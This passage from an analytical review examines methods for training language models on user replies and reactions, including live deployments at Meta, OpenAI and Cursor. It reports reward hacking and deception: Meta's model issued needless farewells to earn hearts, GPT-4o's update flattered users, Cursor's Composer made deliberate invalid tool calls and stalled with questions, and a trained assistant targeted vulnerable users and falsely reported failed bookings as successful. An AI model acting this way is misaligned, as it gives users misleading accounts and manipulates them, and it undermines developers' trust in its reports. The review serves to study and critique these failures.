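A few requests for changes can outweigh many satisfied users whose replies give a near-zero signal. Suppose again that 100 people ask for a recipe and five then want it vegan, while the other 95 are happy with the Parmesan and change the subject. If the vegan request cuts the probability of "Parmesan" from 50% to 1%, the token's advantage is −3.91 in those five conversations and about zero in the other 95.

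The choice of teacher makes this worse. In SDPO, the teacher is the current model with an extra message in its prompt, so it changes as training proceeds. When that message is unrelated, the teacher's predictions match the current model's, however much training has already changed them. In the simplest calculation, training would stop only when the probability of "Parmesan" had fallen to 1% for everyone. With a teacher frozen at its starting weights, the 95 conversations would push the probability back up, and it would settle at about 44%. Real training stops long before either limit, but the probability still moves in the same direction.

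### Does the method maximise what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO implicitly maximises the user's latent reward, meaning how much the user values the answer. One assumption is that users choose their next message partly by how rewarding it is:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

Here r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other assumption is that the model treats the message as evidence about the answer, in the way Bayes' rule prescribes:

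π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

The advantage of the whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y). The researchers call these assumptions highly stylised and offer the result as intuition.

Even if the assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Z depends on the answer and doesn't cancel, unlike the normalising term in DPO, so the answer with the highest reward may not have the highest advantage. The averaged advantage is also a KL divergence between the replies to an answer and users' replies in general, so it can't be negative, even if everyone hates the answer.

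The second assumption also conflicts with how the method handles complaints. Suppose users write "too long" after 40% of long emails and 2% of short ones, and the model is equally likely to write either. By Bayes' rule, the complaint raises the probability that the email was long from 50% to 95%, so under this assumption training would encourage long emails. SDPO instead discourages them because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance to follow. The derivation therefore doesn't explain SDPO's success, which depends on the model's ability to follow instructions.

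### Rewriting the answer

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two methods of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second is for requests that drew no comment. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using a profile of the user summarised from past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

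The user messages came from WildChat, but the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regenerate the assistant's replies. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer might therefore not fit the Llama answer in the training data. In SDPO's data, the complaint fits the logged answer, but the model being trained might never have written that answer.

The table compares each method with a version that lacks the user's information. In the real-user test, OpenAI's o3 model judged answers on behalf of 100 WildChat users, based on their past conversations. The score is the win rate against the original ChatGPT answers.

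| Training | Real-user test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fresh answers, without the comment | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites, with the comment | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Users' comments added 5.7 points on the real-user test but about one point or less on the standard benchmarks, where nearly all of the gain came from other parts of the training. This would be expected if many of the comments express personal wishes. Ten people compared answers and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare the RLHI models with the versions trained without comments or profiles.

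The researchers also tested rewrites on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong but not how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Separating the verdict from the hint

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such an agent while people use it, and takes two kinds of signal from users' replies. A judge model votes several times on whether a reply shows that the agent's previous answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes a GRPO reward. When the judge also finds a meaningful correction in the reply, it condenses that correction into a short hint, which replaces the user's message in a version of self-distillation.

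The status-email reply would probably produce a vote of −1 and a hint such as "keep the email short". "Thanks, looks good" would produce only a vote.

Hints can change token probabilities drastically, so the method has two safeguards. The judge writes several hints, and the system picks the one that keeps the teacher's most likely tokens closest to the model's own. The system also caps the change in log-probability. The researchers used a cap of 1 for personal agents, which would change the −3.00 for "Additionally" in the earlier example to −1.

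In the test, Qwen3-32B simulated three users: a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three | Separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
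| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slowest, probably because many replies contain no correction. Hints helped when added to votes, but the choice of hint mattered. In a test with a larger model, randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, slightly slower than votes alone (15.8). For a single user, storing notes worked as well as changing the model's weights.

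These preferences were also unusually easy to learn, because simple markers such as bold text, answer length or the phrase "well done!" determined whether the user was satisfied.

| Method | Use of the reply | Who wrote the replies | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Rescores each token of the old answer | Real WildChat users, simulated users for personalisation | None |
| RLHI | Guides a rewrite or adds to a user profile | Real WildChat users, simulated users for mathematics | 10 raters |
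| OpenClaw-RL | Gives a vote and sometimes a hint | Simulated users | None |

SDPO's personalisation results are similar to OpenClaw-RL's. After Qwen3-4B was trained on 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries, the model that had played the user rated the trained model's answers above the original's more than 85% of the time. Cursor has trained its coding model on its own customers' reactions, but none of the three studies did this with a live product.

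### Comments that point to the mistake

Self-distillation works best when the added text shows where the answer went wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on difficult mathematics problems. The added text was either a complete reference solution or a critique by a larger model, which repeated the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there.

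| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The test had only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap between the last two majority scores is a difference of four problems. The researchers also reported each method's best score during training, which tends to inflate all the scores.

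The token advantages help explain the result. With the critique, the strong negative values appeared just after the error. With the reference solution, nearly every token got a negative advantage, even in a fully correct answer, because the reference was worded differently and solved the problem another way. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* similarly reports that a critique lowered the probability of what followed the error and made self-correction more likely, while a correct solution did not.

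Kara and Ersoy found two other problems that could arise with ordinary users' replies. When the critique was only "This step is correct", correct steps also got negative advantages, because the teacher no longer had the original wording in its prompt and drifted towards other phrasings. SDPO's prompt doesn't contain the old answer either, so "that's right" could have the same effect. When the critique quoted the wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher tended to copy the quoted text, which gave the error a positive advantage. A user who pastes a bad paragraph and writes "this is wrong" underneath might therefore reinforce it.

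Raw feedback may be especially hard to use when there is only one answer to learn from, as in a chat log. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO's accuracy declined when the model made one attempt per task and had no successful attempts for comparison. Having the model first diagnose the failure reversed the decline. This feedback came from the task environment, and most users' complaints would need even more interpretation.

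### Users who are wrong, hostile or upset

Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the reply lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 95% to 30%, the token gets an advantage of −1.15, and SDPO trains the model to give the correct answer less often. SDPO has no step that checks whether the user is right.

SDPO's only protection is the model's own resistance to false claims, which may be weak. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model deferred to some extent to claims in its prompt, even before post-training. Every post-trained version also sometimes dropped an answer when the user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held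 answers as often as loosely held ones. Nobody has measured how much of this deference SDPO would make permanent.

Hostile users could also repeatedly steer a model towards unsafe answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt for how the model should interpret feedback, but haven't tested this.

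RLHI uses a stronger filter. It drops rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, then removes other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the gain on the real-user test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter could catch the Sydney rewrite if the reward model scores the correct answer higher. But a method meant to learn from users then depends heavily on a conventional reward model and is exposed to its biases.

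OpenClaw-RL's judge checks whether a reply contains a correction, but not whether the correction is true or the user's goal is acceptable. A simulated student wanted to hide the use of AI in homework, and the system took about 12 sessions to learn to help with this.

If an upset user writes only "this is useless", OpenClaw-RL would probably give the answer a −1 vote and produce no hint. The vote would count against the whole answer even if the user was angry about something else. The reply would also give SDPO no instruction to follow, so its effect there is hard to predict.

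In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to limit such damage by splitting each message into parts before self-distillation. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a "Spec" if it fits the request but isn't required. Anything ambiguous, conflicting or unrelated is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it.

In the status email example, "way too long" is a Fix because the user had asked for a short email, while "thanks I guess" is Null. The vegan request is a Spec. Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Specs train a second component, which decides whether each new answer needs a refinement. The method also penalises drift from a frozen copy of the model, a safeguard that SDPO lacks in the Parmesan example.

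This approach handles personal wishes and pure emotion better than it handles false corrections. The model itself sorts the parts of the user's reply, so if the user persuades it that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may classify that mistake as a Fix.

### When learning from feedback decays

Errors can also build up as a model keeps learning from its users. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. The study covers 127 runs, some a year long.

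Kongsilp compared several judges. One used the true outcome. Another was the learning model itself, which reviewed its attempts along with the user's comments. A third was a separate model, frozen throughout, that read only the request and the user's reaction. The first version of this third judge learned mainly from WildReward's satisfaction labels and treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise. Kongsilp then built two more versions. The table shows average scores out of 100 on tasks the model had not practised, where untrained models scored about 13.

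| Judge | Simulated users | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Realistic | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The learning model, with the user's comments | Plain-spoken | 15 | 5 on day 365 |
| Separate reader, second version | Realistic | 23 | – |
| Separate reader, third version | Realistic | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

The self-judging model reached 52 in the first week before it declined. The second reader's five runs split into two groups, which its average hides. Two ended at 55 and 57, close to the true-outcome judge, and three collapsed after the first night. In those three, the reader had wrongly scored polite goodbyes as successes. One shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, although the model had bought nothing for them.

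The third reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. It misread 1.0% of polite exits and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14 but had fallen to 9–22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong, but they had only about two a day, compared with 20 or more for the true-outcome judge. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

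The results may depend on the task. The model learned little in the shop except to complete a purchase, and a collapsed model had stopped buying. Kongsilp also designed the third reader after seeing the second fail, and the third reader's instructions include an example almost identical to the polite exits in the test.

A separate customer-service test shows that reading replies correctly isn't enough when users don't know whether the work was done. The simulated customers couldn't see the database that the agent was supposed to update, so they sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. The reader interpreted their replies correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Its completion rate also fell, to 13%, when it learned only from attempts that had succeeded, perhaps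 because most of those came from one kind of task.

Kongsilp's model learned from whole attempts, so these results don't apply directly to SDPO. A polite "thanks for trying" gives SDPO no instruction, and might do less harm than it does when a model learns from the attempt as a success. But SDPO can also lose earlier gains. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, without any user replies. After the first stage, the model scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

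That version of SDPO used a frozen teacher. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the current model at each step, performance fell to near zero after the third stage. Kleine Buening and colleagues update the teacher to match the current model at every step. They found no such problem in their own test of forgetting, but it covered only 1,500 exchanges with simulated users and three preferences that didn't conflict.

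## What happens when live user reactions become the reward

Most of the experiments on learning from replies used old logs or simulated users, but Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have trained models on the reactions of people using their products. At all three, the model learned to raise its reward in ways nobody had intended. Almost all the figures below come from the companies themselves.

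### Meta and the heart emoji

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so on about 0.1% of the model's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these reactions into a reward.

They chose hearts partly because users who sent them tended to come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who send hearts to a chatbot may already enjoy using it.

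The reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, estimates the chance that a message will receive a heart. Its training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history. Messages with hearts made up 10% of the set, about a hundred times their natural share. The other 900,000 messages counted as negative examples, although most of the users who received them had probably expressed no opinion.

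The data contained no preference pairs, so the researchers checked how much that mattered. They took a public dataset of pairs, kept one answer from each and trained a reward model to label it as chosen or rejected. This model was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, as is usual.

Han and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted real behaviour by scoring ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tried it on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, though even 0.80 would be strong. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting behaviour once a model is trained to raise it.

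The main experiment trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three, but gave predicted hearts a different weight for each. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
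| Live heart rate, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate version received roughly 100 more and the aggressive one 280 more. The reported margins of error put the two gains at 1–19% and 19–37%. Those margins treat every prompt as independent, but some users leave many hearts and others none, so the real uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

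Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. If the scores are accurate, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that raters would prefer a typical baseline answer about 56% of the time.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. This limit is a reason for caution because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone made models less accurate.

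### Why farewells earned hearts

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that has gone well, so the heart goes to the model's goodbye even if an earlier answer deserved it. In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

The reward model learned to associate farewells with heart reactions, and the policy started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. One high-scoring reply to a greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version answered with a new farewell every turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since questions keep a conversation open.

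If Meta had known how much more readily people react at the end of a chat, it could have used propensity weighting to reduce the bonus for farewells. But this would not have reassigned the credit to the earlier answer.

Training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour. In Meta's method, the policy writes four answers to a prompt and learns from the one with the highest score. If answers containing "bye" always scored highest, this selection alone would raise their share from 0.72% to 2.8% in one round (1 − 0.9928⁴). Meta ran about 10,000 training steps, so the other two rewards and the KL penalty presumably kept these answers from becoming much more common.

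The farewells probably brought in few of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" kept their twofold advantage, the additional 2.1% of messages would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%, out of a total gain of 28%. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the brighter tone. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one, but they hadn't tested this.

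### OpenAI and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

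OpenAI gave its fullest explanation a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

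A modest change in weights could give a flattering answer a higher total reward than a plain one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.3 lower on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Net reward for flattery | Effect on the odds of flattery (β = 0.1) |
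|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.14 | Multiplied by 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 | Multiplied by 1.2 |

In the first row training suppresses flattery, and in the second it slightly encourages it. Users' taste for flattery is the same in both.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also seemed to like the new model in a live test. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward: a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

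OpenAI wrote in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer-term measure might not have helped. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, people in the live test were also more likely to return to this version each day. Daily returns don't measure satisfaction months later, but they are the kind of longer-term measure a company can collect before a release.

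The thumbs reward may not have caused all of the sycophancy. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. These included the March version that OpenAI restored, which came out before that reward was introduced.

As its main remedy, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its review.

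### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. In 2026 the company described how it retrains the model on customers' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version.
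2. Convert users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights.
3. Run the new version through coding tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
4. Release it and start again.

The speed lets the model learn almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Training on data from an older version would make it easier to reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps. The reward is still noisy, so the method needs large batches to make progress.

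Live tests of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't say how long an edit had to stay in place to count.

Two unwanted habits appeared during training. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, and the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average. A discarded example counts as 0, so an invalid call has a higher average reward than attempting the task whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor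 fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer's second habit was putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to classify as a fault, because some such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. But part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer could not be penalised for code it never wrote. The reward also didn't penalise asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but doesn't say what it changed.

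Meta's heart-trained models asked fewer questions and Cursor's asked more. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that reward hacking is "harder for the model to get away with" when real people are trying to get work done. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas users of a live product object, and their complaints alert developers to each hack.

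Part of the argument is that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better. This is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want, so this condition rules it out by assumption.

Cursor's own two cases give the claim little support. The company found the evasive questions by monitoring the edit rate, and it mentions no complaints about them. It doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. While it was discarding training examples with broken calls, any annoyance they caused could not have affected the reward. Simulated training also reveals more reward hacking than the argument suggests, since Cursor reports finding it in the artificial coding tasks it used for a later model, Composer 2.5.

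The other two companies' experience is mixed. Meta's users left more hearts for the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. ChatGPT's users exposed the sycophancy within days, but through public complaints after the small live test had missed it. OpenAI began its rollback about three days after the release was complete, and in that time a five-hour loop could have produced 14 more versions.

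Users may also adapt to a model in ways that make the figures misleading. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's first drafts are so good that most users bring it something difficult next, while most users of the old model make another routine request. Over two requests each, the old model succeeds 86.7% of the time and the new one 81.1%. The old model would therefore score higher in a live test, although the new one is at least as good on both kinds of request.

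The same effect can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. For example, if 90% of small edits and 60% of large ones stayed in the code, and users asked for equal numbers of each, 75% of edits would survive overall. If disappointed users then shifted from large edits to small ones until small edits made up 56% of requests, the overall share would rise to 76.8%, a relative rise of 2.4%, which is slightly more than Cursor's gain. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Cursor's figures can't rule it out. Li recommends reporting results separately for each important type of request.

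An earlier Cursor system shows why acceptance rates should be reported with the number of suggestions. Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, also learned from live reactions. Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which means programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Showing them fewer bad suggestions was an improvement, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest a much more useful model.

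Cursor's claim holds best for failures that users notice quickly and have a reason to correct. Programmers often notice when code doesn't run, but they are less likely to notice a security flaw that causes trouble six months later, long after the reward for that edit was set.

### When only a few users can be exploited

Users are likely to complain about a habit that a model shows to everyone, such as flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could learn a harmful habit and show it only to the users who reward it.

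The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, with repeated rounds of KTO, which needs no preference pairs. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but the researchers instructed a minority to approve when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. The descriptions of these susceptible users contained hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent.

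Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement raises approval among susceptible users from 30% to 90% and cuts it among the others from 80% to 20%. A model then gets the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users, however few they are, if it can tell the groups apart.

| Policy | Average approval |
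|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 80.2% |

A model that can tell groups of users apart gets the most reward by treating them differently, no matter how small the minority is. A live test would show a gain of about one percentage point and no sign of harm.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks didn't detect the problem. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained models scored about the same on these benchmarks as before training, presumably because the benchmarks contain few cues that would trigger the behaviour.

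Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that an LLM judge flagged as harmful worked better in some settings, but in another it led to a different kind of manipulation. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave the assistant good ratings. When trained with the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which the judge often failed to flag.

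Users also don't always expose reward hacking. That booking assistant's users were pleased with work it hadn't done, and Kongsilp's simulated customers made the same mistake.

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can arise from ordinary training, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' reactions into the simulation, and deploying such models to real people would have raised ethical problems. The hints about character made the groups easy to tell apart, although the targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on exploitable feedback.

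Real products have vulnerable minorities of users, and they can be much smaller than 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate, made after it released GPT-5, that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Harm to a group that small can have little effect on an average across all users, even though the group includes hundreds of thousands of people. The estimate doesn't show that training on feedback harmed them.

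### Signals, delays and counterweights

| | Meta | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Heart on a message | Thumbs up or down | Surviving edits, dissatisfied follow-ups |
| What it tended to measure | Warm tone, end of a pleasant chat | Approval, including approval of agreement | Whether the work was usable soon afterwards |
| When it arrived | During the chat | During the chat | Within about an hour |
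| Counterweight | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Primary reward, which the update weakened | Coding tests, monitoring |
| Unwanted result | Needless farewells | Sycophancy | Broken tool calls, evasive questions |

Cursor's signal comes closest to measuring whether the output worked. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually looked at it or run it, whereas a heart or a thumbs up may record only how an answer felt to read. The helpfulness ratings in the writing-assistant experiment had a similar weakness.

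Meta had the most informative check on the heart reward, a helpfulness reward model that learned from trained raters instead of hearts. Its separate score showed that helpfulness fell when the language model was optimized for hearts. Meta also needed a safety reward because users seldom send hearts to a refusal, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering that model's training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to correct the problem. The rate of safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

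OpenAI's primary reward also counterbalanced live user reactions until the update reduced its influence. The last safeguard was the judgement of a few testers, who had no measurements to weigh against the live results.

### Developers who hold back

Some developers have since decided not to train directly on users' reactions. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications for videos. Clicks on these notifications depend heavily on details such as a celebrity's name or a specific number. *PushGen* found that reinforcement learning could amplify this bias until the model invented details to attract clicks. The system now learns to write from examples and uses a reward model only to choose among its drafts.

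xAI kept users out of the reward when it trained Grok 4.1 for style and personality, and used other language models as judges. It then compared the model with its predecessor on live traffic, where users preferred the new one 64.78% of the time, according to xAI. A result like that can't distinguish a better answer from a more flattering one. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) therefore adds useful information by reporting a sycophancy test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Gizmodo gives the scores as 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without, where lower is better.

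Meta itself has become more cautious in a different product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, and concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward. They found four problems:

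- Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the activity.
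- The scores depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The second problem produced Meta's farewells. The team kept two of the predictors, for thumbs up and for continuing the conversation, but used them only to help rank candidate answers for later training. Choosing the best of k answers can make any one answer at most k times as likely in a single round, which limits how much that round can change the model. The changes can still build up over many rounds, as they may have done with hearts.

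Reward hacking continued after annotators' judgements replaced users' reactions. Before version 12 was released, a reward model trained on conversations from real users scored its answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, but another trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%, while most other versions had raised it. Emoji use had also jumped.

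Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and try to keep the preference for a new version below 65%. The next three versions met this limit and engagement rose again. The limit is a rule of thumb drawn mainly from one failure. Meeting it also doesn't show whether the extra engagement was good for users, because engagement was the goal the live tests measured.
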